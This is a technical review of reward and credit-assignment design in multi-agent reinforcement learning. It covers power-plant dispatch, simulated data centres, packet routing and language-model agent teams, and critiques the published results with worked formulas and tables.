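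$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big[c(P_{t-1}) - c(P_t)\big] = c(P_{-1}) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(P_t).$$

Each hour's cost counts against the agent when it occurs, with weight $\gamma^t$, and is credited back as the default an hour later, with weight $\gamma^{t+1}$, so only a fraction $1-\gamma$ of it remains. The dispatch experiments used $\gamma = 0.75$, so an agent learns as if its own fuel cost a quarter of the real price. Without discounting, the costs would cancel completely except in the last hour of the day, which no hour follows.

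The agent's own emissions shrink by the same fraction, so the relative weight of its own fuel and its own emissions stays as the designer set it. Effects that pass through the slack generator are different, because they depend on demand and on what the other agents do, both of which change from hour to hour.

Let $v_t$ be the gain to the system in hour $t$ if a certain generator runs high instead of low. With its previous output as the default, the agent earns $v_t$ for switching up, loses $v_t$ for switching down, and earns nothing for staying where it is. The decision to run high in hour $t$ adds $v_t$ now, but it also raises the default for the next hour, so its total contribution is

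$$v_t - \gamma v_{t+1}.$$

If the gain is the same every hour, this equals $(1-\gamma)v$, which has the right sign, but the sign can be wrong when the gain is about to rise. Suppose running high is worth 1 this hour and 2.5 the next, the generator starts low, and the day ends after the second hour.

| Behaviour | Gain in G, discounted | D in hour 1 | D in hour 2 | Total D, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
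| High in both hours | 2.875 | +1 | 0 | 1 |
| Low, then high | 1.875 | 0 | +2.5 | 1.875 |

The system does better if the generator runs high in both hours, but the agent earns more by waiting until its help is worth more. A fixed default, such as the generator's minimum output, would remove the incentive to wait. For running high in both hours, the agent would then earn 1 in the first hour and 2.5 in the second.

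The formulas printed in 2018 compute the counterfactual cost and emissions by replacing the agent's own cost and emissions with those of the previous hour. They leave every other generator as it is, including the slack generator, even though the slack generator would have produced more if the agent had produced less. The formulas recalculate the slack generator's output only for the penalty.

Taken literally, this means that the slack generator's fuel and emissions cancel out of $D$. The theorem then doesn't apply even within one hour, because the subtracted term contains the slack generator's actual output, which depends on the agent's latest action. An agent with $D$ would receive its own cost and emissions at a quarter of their weight, plus its effect on the penalty. Only the penalty would discourage it from shifting generation to the slack generator.

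If the program followed these formulas, the large gap between $L$ and $D$ comes mostly from the penalty, and is weak evidence of how much it helps to count the slack generator's fuel and emissions. The smaller weight on the agent's own costs would also have made the penalty relatively stronger, which may have helped by keeping the slack generator off the steepest part of its emissions curve. A run with local rewards plus the global penalty would test this, but the papers do not include one.

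### Same weights, different compromise

Only the 2017 paper on this plant varied the weights, and it tested $G$ alone, with and without the three hints. Mannion and colleagues trained agents with five weightings, ranging from 0.2 on cost and 0.3 on emissions to 0.3 on cost and 0.2 on emissions, always with 0.5 on the penalty. They pooled the best outcomes from all five to calculate one hypervolume per run, so the results do not show whether agents with more weight on emissions emitted less.

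A continuous version of the task gives clearer evidence about compromises between cost and emissions. The agents ran the plant for 480,000 hours without a reset, with weights of 0.25 on cost and 0.25 on emissions throughout. The researchers measured performance over the last 240,000 hours and averaged it over 30 runs.

| Reward | Cost ($ million per day) | Emissions (thousand lb per day) |
|---|---|---|
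| Global + High | 2.754 | 389 |
| Global + Mixed | 2.797 | 382 |
| Global, G | 2.824 | 406 |
| Global + Low | 2.959 | 568 |

High gave the lowest cost and Mixed the lowest emissions, and both differences were statistically significant. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the hints led the agents to different compromises under identical weights. Mannion and colleagues call this the first empirical evidence of such an effect, and suggest that designers could use hints to express a preference between objectives.

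Moving from High to Mixed costs about $43,600 a day and avoids 7,340 pounds of emissions, or about $5.90 a pound. With equal weights and emissions multiplied by 10, the designer values avoiding a pound at $10, so Mixed is the better choice if the penalty is again left out. High would be better only if the designer gave cost more than about 63% of the weight shared by the two objectives. Yet High looks better by the measures researchers usually report, since in the 24-hour version it learned fastest and its best outcomes dominated those of the other methods.

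The two outcomes differ by less than 2% on each objective, far less than the damage from local rewards. Still, this is the clearest case in the dispatch experiments where changing the reward moves agents along the trade-off instead of making both objectives worse.

### One agent for each objective

A designer can also divide the work by objective instead of by generator. *Dual-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Low-Carbon Economic Dispatch in Wind-Integrated Microgrids* (2026) trains one agent to reduce operating cost and another to reduce carbon emissions and wasted wind power. Both propose settings for the whole system, and the controller applies a blend,

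$$a = \alpha\, a_{\text{cost}} + \beta\, a_{\text{carbon}},$$

with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that change during training. The test system is a small network with thermal generators, wind power and customers who can shift some of their demand to other hours.

| Measure, over one day | Single agent | Two agents | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | $422,867 | $351,894 | 16.8% |
| Carbon emissions | 3,978 t | 3,527 t | 11.3% |
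| Wasted wind power | 1,657 MWh | 1,404 MWh | 15% |

The single agent used an older learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), while the two agents used two newer ones. The paper states that it lacks a comparison with either of the newer algorithms alone, or with conventional optimisation. The improvement could therefore come from the newer algorithms rather than from splitting the objectives.

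The split is also incomplete, because the cost agent's reward includes a penalty for wasted wind and a carbon charge that starts at $30 a tonne and rises in steps. Carbon and wasted wind therefore influence both agents. Even if $\alpha$ and $\beta$ were equal, the system would put more emphasis on carbon than those weights suggest.

Blending actions is not the same as weighting objectives. Suppose the cost agent wants a generator to run at 70% of its range and the carbon agent wants 30%. If both learn from the results of the blended action, each has a reason to exaggerate. With equal blending weights, the cost agent ends up proposing 100% and the carbon agent 0%, and the generator runs at 50%. The same reasoning gives these outcomes for other weights:

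| Blending weight on the cost agent | Cost agent proposes | Carbon agent proposes | Generator runs at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 87.5% | 0% | 70% |

When the blending weight is between 0.3 and 0.7, the output level equals the weight, regardless of how much each agent would gain from a change. Outside that range, the output is exactly the level one agent prefers, and the other agent has no influence. If cutting output from 50% to 40% would avoid a great deal of carbon at almost no cost, a weighted sum of the objectives would favour the cut, but the blend would stay at 50%.

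### Other ways to guide the generators

Some researchers avoid a slack generator by correcting the agents' decisions. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Multi-Objective Optimization for Generation Scheduling in Power Systems* describes a scheduling method for 10 to 100 generating units, with one agent per unit. If the agents switch on too few units to meet demand, the simulation switches on more in a set order, and if they switch on too many, it turns some off. These corrections speed up learning and prevent shortages, but their order also affects the compromise between cost and emissions. If the simulation always switched on the cheapest idle unit, every correction for a shortage would favour lower cost, whatever the weight on emissions.

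*Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) keeps a shared reward but gives each generator its own training signal. The reward has one term for the balance between supply and demand and another that compares the actual cost with the lowest possible cost of producing the same total. During training, a conventional solver finds the cheapest way to meet the current demand. Each generator's signal depends on whether its command moves towards or away from its part of that solution, so the method doesn't need to compute counterfactuals.

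Both terms reach their best value, zero, at the solver's solution, so they do not conflict there. But no single schedule minimises both fuel cost and emissions. To use the method for them, a designer would need a solver that finds the best schedule for the chosen weights, and the agents would then inherit that schedule's trade-off.

Simulations of electricity markets often use local rewards deliberately, because real generating companies pursue their own profit. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) rewards each simulated company with its net profit and adds a policy-maker agent whose reward depends on the cost and emissions of the whole system. The companies have reason to follow the policy-maker's weighting of cost against emissions only where prices and rules affect their profits.

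This makes high emissions in such a simulation hard to interpret. They could result from the companies' incentives, which the researchers want to study, or from agents failing to learn what was in their own interest. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025), which also trains its agents independently, warns that the agents cannot properly separate the effects of their own actions from everything else happening in the market, and that the method does not guarantee that they will reach an equilibrium.

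## Simulated data centres and networks: blending own and shared rewards

In most of the experiments so far, each agent received a purely local, global or difference reward. Reward mixing instead gives each agent a weighted blend of its own reward and other agents' rewards. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) gives a common form,

$$r_i^{\text{mixed}} = (1-\lambda)\, r_i + \lambda \sum_j r_j ,$$

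where agents are fully selfish at λ = 0 and all receive the same total at λ = 1. The method needs no counterfactual, which makes it easy to apply, and engineers have also used blended rewards in live auctions.

Mixing can only pass on effects that some agent's reward already counts. In the original three-plant example, no plant's reward includes the reserve, so blending the plants' rewards would not persuade any of them to run high. Suppose the reserve becomes a fourth agent with its own reward. A plant that runs high then lowers its own reward by 1.5 and raises the reserve's by 4. If each agent puts a weight of α on its own reward and divides the rest equally among the other three, running high changes the plant's blended reward by

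$$-1.5\,\alpha + 4\,\frac{1-\alpha}{3},$$

which is positive only when α is below about 0.47. At α = 0.8 the plants would share some reward and still all run low. How much sharing is enough depends on how large the effects on other agents are, so a value that works in one system may fail in another.

### Three agents in one data centre

*SustainDC* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated data centre for testing learning agents. One agent decides whether to postpone flexible computing jobs, run them immediately or work through the queue. A second raises or lowers the temperature of the cooling air. A third charges or discharges a battery. They act every 15 minutes for 31 simulated days, and their joint goal is to minimise the total carbon footprint.

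Let $E$ be the energy that the servers and cooling system use in one step, $C$ the carbon footprint of the whole data centre, including the battery's effect, and $P$ a penalty for postponed jobs that remain unfinished or get dropped. The agents' own rewards are

$$r_{\text{shift}} = -(C + P), \qquad r_{\text{cool}} = -E, \qquad r_{\text{battery}} = -C .$$

Each agent receives a blend of all three:

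$$R_i = \alpha\, r_i + \frac{1-\alpha}{2} \sum_{j \ne i} r_j .$$

Subtracting one agent's blended reward from another's gives

$$R_i - R_j = \frac{3\alpha - 1}{2}\,(r_i - r_j),$$

so all three agents receive the same reward only at α = 1/3. Above that value each agent favours its own reward, and below it each favours the others'. Hewlett Packard Enterprise's *Reward Functions*, part of the simulator's documentation, labels 0.33 "Collaborative" and 1.0 "Independent", and gives 0.8 as the default.

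### Mixing changes the objectives too

In the power plant example every agent weights cost and emissions equally, so mixing changes only how the agents share credit. The SustainDC agents start with different objectives, so mixing also changes what each one is trying to achieve. Multiplying out the formula gives these weights:

| α | Agent | Weight on carbon | Weight on energy | Weight on job penalty |
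|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load shifting | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | Cooling | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Battery | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Load shifting | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.8 | Cooling | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.8 | Battery | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | All three | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | Load shifting | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | Cooling | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | Battery | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

At α = 1 the cooling agent learns from energy alone. At α = 0.8 its reward is 0.8 energy and 0.2 carbon, plus a tenth of a penalty for jobs it does not schedule. (These weights apply to whatever scale each reward uses, so normalisation can shift the real exchange rate further.)

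Two of the agents' rewards also overlap in the "independent" setting (α = 1). The battery agent already receives the global reward, which is the carbon footprint of the whole data centre, and the load-shifting agent receives that reward plus its penalty. Mixing moves both agents' rewards slightly away from the stated goal. Even at α = 1/3, where the agents share one reward, that reward includes energy and the job penalty as well as carbon.

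Some of these changes should matter little. Carbon in any step is energy multiplied by the grid's carbon intensity, so a cooling setting that saves energy in that step usually saves carbon too. The two goals can differ for the cooling agent only when its current choice affects later steps. The battery agent cannot change the servers' energy use or the job queue, so those terms only add noise to its reward. The load-shifting agent does face a conflict between the two goals, because the hours with the cleanest electricity may also be hot hours when cooling takes more energy.

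A designer could therefore want different blends for different agents. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) points out that reward sharing has usually given every agent the same blend. With identical blends, some agents may neglect their own task and work only for the shared reward.

### Testing three values of α

Naug and colleagues tested α = 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1 with independent PPO. They took 0.8 from earlier work, including a study of wave-energy generators. Their supplement gives these averages over 12 runs:

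| Measure | α = 1.0 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon footprint (kg CO₂) | 176.3 | 176.2 | 176.4 |
| Cooling energy (kWh) | 415.2 | 414.6 | 415.3 |
| Server energy (kWh) | 932.8 | 932.8 | 932.9 |
| Task queue | 12.5 | 9.5 | 15.7 |
| Water use (litres) | 445.6 | 445.8 | 446.2 |

They conclude that sharing rewards can improve performance. Carbon, the joint goal, differs by 0.1% between the best and worst settings, and cooling energy, server energy and water use differ by less than 0.2%. Only the task queue changes noticeably. Compared with α = 1, it is 24% shorter at α = 0.8 and 26% longer at α = 0.1.

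The weights plausibly explain why the queue was longest at α = 0.1. At that setting, the penalty has a weight of only 0.1 in the reward of the load-shifting agent, which controls the queue, and 0.45 in the rewards of each of the two agents that cannot affect it. In the published code, the penalty for one dropped job is 10 points, compared with roughly 1 point at most for a step's carbon footprint, so multiplying the penalty by 0.1 gives the load-shifting agent much less reason to avoid dropping jobs. The weights don't explain why the queue was longer at α = 1 than at α = 0.8, since the penalty has more weight at α = 1.

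Chance could explain that. The supplement gives no error bars, and in a separate benchmark of five runs for a data centre in New York, agents with α = 0.8 had a carbon footprint of 179.6 kg and a queue of 20.9. Naug and colleagues do not give the location for the α test, but its energy and water figures are close to those for New York. If that test also used New York, repeating one setting changed the results far more than changing α did.

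The main paper shows the α results only on a radar chart, which makes the differences look larger because it rescales each measure by its mean and standard deviation. If these were calculated from the three settings shown, a carbon range of 0.2 kg and a queue range of 6.2 cover almost the same distance on the page.

The test also leaves out α = 1/3, the one value at which the agents share a single reward, so it doesn't show whether full sharing would beat partial sharing. It also doesn't show how close the agents came to the best possible result because, as Naug and colleagues acknowledge, that result is unknown.

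### Carbon rose when agents learned to reduce it

Another SustainDC experiment is a better test of whether the system follows its stated goal. Naug and colleagues replaced one or two of the learning agents at a time with fixed rules. The fixed rule for the computing load was to postpone nothing.

| Learning agents | Carbon footprint (kg CO₂) | Cooling and server energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling only | 153.6 | 1,317 |
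| Cooling and battery | 155.4 | 1,317 |
| Cooling and load shifting | 156.0 | 1,316 |
| All three | 155.2 | 1,309 |

The carbon footprint was lowest when the cooling agent worked alone, although its own reward is based on energy. Adding the two agents whose own rewards include carbon raised the footprint by 1.1%, while energy use fell by 0.6%. These differences are small and come from five runs without error bars, so they may be noise, but they give no evidence that the carbon rewards reduced carbon. Naug and colleagues also found that the battery agent had trouble timing its charging under independent PPO.

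The learning algorithm mattered more than α. In California, switching from independent PPO to HAPPO lowered carbon by 6.4% but made the task queue almost six times as long. The paper reports α only for independent PPO, so part of this change could come from different rewards.

Adding a shared reward term can worsen results when the algorithm already handles coordination. *Cooperative EV Charging Assignment Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares independent learners with the value-splitting method QMIX. A reward for balancing the load across charging stations gives independent learners information they would otherwise lack. QMIX already receives the whole network's load during training, and its agents did better without this reward.

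*Carbon Footprint Reduction for Sustainable Data Centers in Real-Time* (Sarkar, Naug and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by the SustainDC group, got better results from combining the three agents. It used a different simulator but the same blend of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In Arizona, the cooling agent alone cut carbon by 8.2% compared with a standard industry controller, and all three agents together cut it by 14.4%. The study tried no other blend, so the saving cannot be credited to reward sharing. The other two agents each received 0.1 of the cooling agent's own reward, which was based on energy cost in this study and on energy use in SustainDC.

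Isolating the effect of sharing credit requires moving credit between agents without changing the objectives. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes such a control for two agents in a cooking task. Under the original reward, when the cook places an ingredient, the cook receives 4.5 points and the supplier 1.5. Under the control, the cook receives all 6 for the same event, so the team's total is unchanged. SustainDC's formula also keeps the total of its three rewards constant, but it redistributes rewards that measure different things.

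### One global reward for several data centres

Lee, Prabawa and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Carbon-Aware AI Data Centers*, share everything. They simulate three AI data centres on a local power network. A workload manager sends training and inference jobs to the centres. Each centre's own agent then decides when to run the training jobs, how many processors to use and how cold to keep the air. The manager and all the centres' agents receive the same global reward:

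$$R = c_1(\text{throughput}) - c_2(\text{cost}) - c_3(\text{carbon}) - c_4(\text{dropped training jobs}) - c_5(\text{dropped inference jobs}).$$

Here every agent receives the designer's weights unchanged, so any mismatch must come from learning or from the weights themselves. Lee and colleagues chose the weights through preliminary experiments instead of a systematic search. After trying several ratios of $c_2$ to $c_3$, they settled on 0.02 as a "practically balanced setting". As a designer would want, a higher ratio gave lower electricity costs and higher emissions, and a lower ratio did the reverse.

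With a ratio of 0.02, avoiding a tonne of carbon is worth $50 if the reward measures carbon in tonnes, as the results table does. If the reward uses kilograms, as the units in the formula suggest, avoiding a kilogram is worth $50.

In a second test, Lee and colleagues removed carbon altogether. They set $c_3$ to zero, hid the carbon intensity of the electricity from the agents and took carbon out of the network operator's calculations. They ran the test with four learning methods. One was MAPPO, which is PPO with a central critic. The other three use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. In the full version, MAT, each agent takes account of the choices made before its own.

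| Method | Change in cost without carbon term | Change in emissions | Change in throughput | Dropped jobs, with and without carbon term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | +3.9% | +2.5% | +6.5% | 10,627 → 6,196 |
| Transformer, simultaneous choices | +0.4% | +0.9% | +2.5% | 14,885 → 7,617 |
| MAT with separate decoders | +5.0% | +9.3% | +7.8% | 6,207 → 401 |
| MAT | +23% | +24% | +7.6% | 419 → 45 |

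When the agents no longer had to reduce carbon, costs rose under all four methods. Cost and carbon both grow with electricity use, so a penalty on carbon also discourages spending. Without that penalty, throughput counts for more relative to electricity, and the agents run more jobs. The trade-off that changed most was between electricity use and finished work, which the ratio of cost to carbon does not measure.

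In the published averages for MAT, removing the carbon term raised the centres' electricity use by about 22%, but carbon per unit of electricity by only about 1%. Nearly all the carbon saving therefore came from using less electricity, and very little from moving work to cleaner places or times. Cooling added 8% to the servers' electricity use with the carbon term and 39% without it. Agents that still pay for electricity have little reason to waste it on cooling, so some of the 24% difference in carbon emissions may reflect worse control of the cooling system rather than a change in priorities.

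The same change in the reward raised emissions by 0.9% to 24%, depending on the learning method. A designer who worked out the effect of a weight with one method could not assume it would be the same with another.

The network operator uses a separate carbon weight, $\lambda$, to balance emissions against power lost in the lines. Like the commuter's weight on cost, $\lambda$ has to pass a threshold before it changes the outcome. Below 0.1, changing it had little effect on either objective. Above 0.1, emissions fell and losses rose. Lee and colleagues chose 0.01, where the weight has little effect, to avoid reducing the network's efficiency.

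The study does not compare the global reward with local, mixed or difference rewards, and its training curves average only three runs. Like many studies in the field, it also has no trial in a working data centre. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) found that 18 of 28 studies of data-centre control used simulation alone.

### Local, global and mixed rewards in packet routing

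An earlier paper, *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* (Mao, Gong and Xiao, 2020), compared the three kinds of reward directly, with one objective. Its simulated routers each divide traffic among several paths. The goal is to keep the busiest link as lightly loaded as possible, so the global reward is 1 minus that link's utilisation, the share of its capacity in use.

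The experiments used two local rewards. One depends only on the links attached to the router, and the other depends on every link the router can send traffic over, however far away. The mixed rewards add the global reward to one of these. In the "fading" versions, the weight on the local part shrinks during training, so the agents' reward approaches the global one. Each reward was tested in 10 runs on each of three networks.

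| Reward | Runs that converged: simple, moderate, complex network | Utilisation of busiest link: simple, moderate, complex network |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 3, 3, 1 | 0.767, 0.733, 0.800 |
| Local, attached links | 5, 4, 3 | 0.800, 0.725, 0.750 |
| Local, reachable links | 5, 5, 2 | 0.740, 0.620, 0.700 |
| Global + attached links | 6, 5, 5 | 0.767, 0.640, 0.720 |
| Global + reachable links | 8, 9, 3 | 0.750, 0.678, 0.733 |
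| Global + attached links, fading | 7, 7, 6 | 0.700, 0.671, 0.733 |
| Global + reachable links, fading | 9, 9, 5 | 0.729, 0.725, 0.650 |

Across the three networks, 7 of 30 runs converged with the global reward, 12 with either local reward, and between 16 and 23 with the mixtures. The gap between the global reward and the best mixtures is too large to be due to chance.

The utilisation figures are weaker evidence because most of them appear to average only the runs that converged. For example, 0.678 could be the average of nine values recorded to one decimal place, but not of ten. If so, the global reward's 0.800 on the complex network comes from a single run. On the moderate network, a purely local reward gave the lowest utilisation, in the half of its runs that converged.

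The global reward is especially hard to learn from here because it depends on one link at a time. If a router improves traffic elsewhere, its reward stays the same until the busiest link changes. A difference reward could have the same problem, since removing a router that does not use the busiest link would not change that link's load. Mao and colleagues left difference rewards out of the comparison, noting that they take more computation.

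Mao and colleagues examined unsuccessful runs with the local reward for attached links on the simple network. In most of them, the most or least loaded link lay beyond a router that no agent controlled. No agent's local reward included those links, so they affected the agents' rewards only when the global reward was added.

A fixed mixture never becomes fully aligned with the goal, because the local part still counts at the end of training. Fading out the local part removes that problem and gave the most reliable convergence, but it made training harder to set up. The agents learn partly from stored experience, and rewards stored early use an outdated weight for the local part, so results depended on how much experience the agents stored and how quickly the weight fell. Mao and colleagues, who call their experiments preliminary, therefore recommend the fixed mixtures.

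## Teams of language models

A language-model agent's action can be a page of text, whereas a simulated router chooses among only a few paths. Developers often split a task among several language-model agents. In the simplest team that researchers train, one agent reads a mathematics question and writes a plan, and another uses both to write the answer. A program then returns 1 if the answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't. This number is a global reward, and both agents have to learn from it.

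### One score for every message

MAGRPO, a version of GRPO for teams, has the team answer each question several times during training. It compares each run's score with the average across those runs and assigns the result to every message in the run.

Suppose the second agent gets a question right 70% of the time without help, and the group's average score is 0.7. A useless plan leaves that success rate unchanged, so it still earns +0.3 in seven runs out of ten. A misleading plan that lowers the rate to 50% still earns +0.3 in half of its runs. Such plans do occur, and *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some pairings the answering agent did better alone than with its partner.

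These errors average out over enough runs. The useless plan gets a credit of −0.7 in the other three runs out of ten, so its average credit is zero, and the misleading plan averages −0.2. The shared score is aligned, like any global reward, but it is noisy. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, a survey of 84 papers and systems, Zhang (2026) lists free-riding among five recurring failures and warns that longer runs can make each decision's effect harder to detect.

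### Replacing one message and running the rest

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, measure a message's effect by running the counterfactual. Their method, C3, works as follows:

1. The team answers a question, and the system records every message.
2. The system returns to the point where one agent was about to write. The agent reads exactly what it read before and writes several alternative messages.
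3. The system inserts one alternative and lets the later agents finish. It records the final score, and can repeat this because the later agents' replies vary.
4. Each alternative's credit is its average score minus the average score of the other alternatives.

If four plans are each continued four times and lead to 4, 3, 1 and 0 correct answers, their credits are +0.67, +0.33, −0.33 and −0.67. COMA makes a similar comparison but uses a critic's predictions instead of real continuations.

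The rerun is exact only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. This is true for agents that read only the question and one another's messages, but not if an agent has changed a live database, because restoring the text does not restore the database. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, proves that when hidden conditions matter, one may be unable to tell from the text, actions and scores whether an action helped or harmed.

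Chen and colleagues tested how well C3 ranks alternative plans in a two-agent team by comparing its ranking with one based on a separate set of 16 continuations per plan. With four continuations, C3's ranking had a correlation of 0.69 with this reference, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. A second set of 16 continuations reached only 0.73, so C3 was close to the highest score the test allowed. A critic trained on the same kind of data reached 0.29, and it still scored lower than C3 with four times as much data. However, the critic was a small network, and it needs no continuations once trained.

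Longer chains are harder. Chen and colleagues split each plan's four continuations into two pairs and checked whether both pairs ranked the first agent's messages in the same order.

| Team | Variance in the messages' true values | Variance from noise | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.077 | 0.023 | 0.64 |
| 3 agents | 0.014 | 0.038 | 0.16 |
| 5 agents | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.15 |
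| 10 agents | 0.003 | 0.049 | 0.01 |

The noise only doubles between 2 and 10 agents, but the differences between messages almost disappear. The first agent in the 10-agent chain just restates the question, so its wording hardly affects the answer. By Chen and colleagues' formula, two independent estimates would each need about 65 continuations per message to reach a correlation of 0.5 in the 10-agent chain, compared with one or two in the two-agent team.

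### Training with C3

Chen and colleagues then trained two-agent teams with three methods, using the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B and eight answers per question. With C3, a team writes two plans and four answers to each plan, which takes 10 messages instead of the 16 needed for eight separate runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the teams scored 69.3% with MAPPO, 74.5% with MAGRPO and 82.8% with C3. Over five training runs, C3's lead over MAGRPO was 8.28 points, with a 95% interval of 7.48 to 9.08. On three other mathematics benchmarks, the differences between C3 and MAGRPO were not statistically significant.

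The 8-point gain came with a limit of 512 tokens per message. With a limit of 2,048, the model scored 88.5% before any training, and C3 raised this by only one point. MAGRPO reached 89.0% before its training broke down. Part of the 8-point gain may therefore come from learning to finish within 512 tokens. An answer that is cut off at the limit scores 0, so a reward for correctness alone can still penalize long answers.

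Reruns also use up the training budget. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on a simple simulated task, giving each the same number of scored runs. C3 fell furthest short of the best possible reward at every team size. With ten agents, the shortfall was 0.273 for C3, 0.125 for a shared score and 0.102 for COSAC, the paper's own method. C3 used many of its runs on counterfactuals, so it could update the agents less often.

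COSAC estimates each agent's contribution from the team's completed runs. It fits a model that predicts the team's score as a sum of separate contributions, then has the later agents write new continuations, which the model scores. This extends the aristocrat utility to agents that act in sequence and needs no extra calls to the real scoring program.

### What removing an agent measures

A simpler counterfactual is to delete an agent's message and let the rest of the team continue. The agent's credit is then a difference reward with silence as the default. Chen and colleagues prove that, compared with C3's target, this shifts the credit of every alternative at a decision point by the same amount. The alternatives therefore keep their order, for the same reason that a different default leaves a power plant's choice unchanged. But the size of the shift varies between decision points, which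 distorts comparisons between agents.

Suppose a planner and a checker can each write a better or a worse message. For each agent, the better message leads to success 90% of the time and the worse one 70% of the time. The team succeeds 60% of the time without the planner and 80% without the checker.

| Message | Credit compared with the agent's average | Credit compared with removal |
|---|---|---|
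| Planner, better | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Planner, worse | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Checker, better | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Checker, worse | −0.1 | −0.1 |

If a message's credit is the change in team reward when that message is removed, the planner's worse message gets as much credit as the checker's better one. This matters if training pools the credits of different agents, but not if it compares each message only with alternatives at the same point, because the credits of those alternatives are all shifted by the same amount.

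More runs would make the estimates less noisy but would not remove the shift. Chen and colleagues measured this shift by deleting the first agent's message at 150 decision points in a three-agent team. At the 52 points where the message had a strong influence and the alternatives differed in value, the shift averaged only +0.02, but the middle half of the values ranged from −0.08 to +0.19, partly because each estimate used few runs.

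### A cheaper counterfactual

Li and colleagues' method, counterfactual credit policy optimisation (CCPO), measures an agent's contribution by removing it from the team, because this takes little computation. Their team has a Thinker, which writes out its reasoning, and a Solver, which writes the answer. For each joint answer, the Solver also answers the question alone. The Thinker's raw credit is the joint score minus the solo score, so the Thinker earns +1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and −1 for the reverse.

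Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver instead receives a blend of the joint and solo scores, after rescaling. The weight on the joint score is

$$g = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\mu/\sigma}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the Thinker's recent credits. If all questions are equally hard and the Thinker raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, $g$ is about 0.54. If it raises accuracy from 50% to 90%, $g$ is about 0.67. The Solver therefore has two aims, working with the Thinker and working alone, and the balance depends on the Thinker's record.

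With GRPO, CCPO gave higher accuracy on MATH500 than a shared score for all four models tested, by 1.0 to 2.2 points, or 5 to 11 questions out of 500. Other results were mixed. On the AMC23 competition problems, accuracy rose from 20% to 35% with the smallest model but fell from 57.5% to 45% with a larger one. With a different training algorithm, another model's MATH500 accuracy fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. Li and colleagues ran each setting once and gave CCPO extra computation, so small gains are weak evidence.

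It is also unclear why CCPO would help the Thinker. Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solo score can reduce noise compared with using the raw shared score, but GRPO already subtracts the group's average. Within a group of runs on one question, the solo answers are independent of the Thinker's messages, so subtracting each run's solo score adds noise. With success rates of 80% together and 70% alone, the variance of the Thinker's raw credit rises from 0.16 to 0.37. Subtracting the average solo score would avoid this noise but give the Thinker the same signal as the shared score, because GRPO removes any constant. The gains may therefore come from the Solver's blended reward or from chance.

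### Shapley values in practice

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for a planner that hands subtasks to workers with tools such as web search. SHARP approximates each worker's Shapley value by removing that worker once, so it doesn't need a run for every possible group of workers.

A worker's difference reward can differ widely from its Shapley value. Suppose a correct answer earns the team a reward of 1. If two workers find the same essential fact, removing either one changes nothing, so each has a difference reward of 0 but a Shapley value of 0.5. If the answer needs a different fact from each worker, removing either one loses the whole reward, so each has a difference reward of 1 and a Shapley value of 0.5.

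SHARP averaged 32.56 on four question-answering benchmarks. MATPO, which uses a shared score, was the best of the other methods and averaged 30.81. On MuSiQue, where questions require several facts, accuracy was 47.0% without the individual credits, 47.6% with credit for the planner only, 48.0% for the workers only and 50.8% for both. On another benchmark, FRAMES, SHARP led MATPO by only 0.19 points.

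Harmful calls to workers, meaning calls whose removal would have improved the result, fell from 5.48% to 4.40% of all calls, while useful calls rose from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, about 83%, made no difference by this measure, though some of those workers may have duplicated one another's useful work. Training rewarded the same kind of credit that the researchers used to count harmful calls, so the fall is not independent evidence of better teamwork.

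### Accuracy alongside other goals

C3 and CCPO were both tested with one objective, a correct answer. SHARP adds a second, valid tool calls. Each agent's reward is

$$\alpha \times \text{team accuracy} + \beta \times \text{own credit} + \gamma \times \text{own valid tool calls}.$$

Accuracy is a shared reward and valid tool use is a local one. The credit term also depends on accuracy, so it changes how much accuracy counts relative to valid tool use. A worker that turns failure into success gains $\alpha + \beta$. The planner's credit is a constant $\lambda$ times the average of its workers' positive credits, so the planner gains $\alpha + \beta\lambda s$, where $s$ is the share of workers whose removal would have caused failure.

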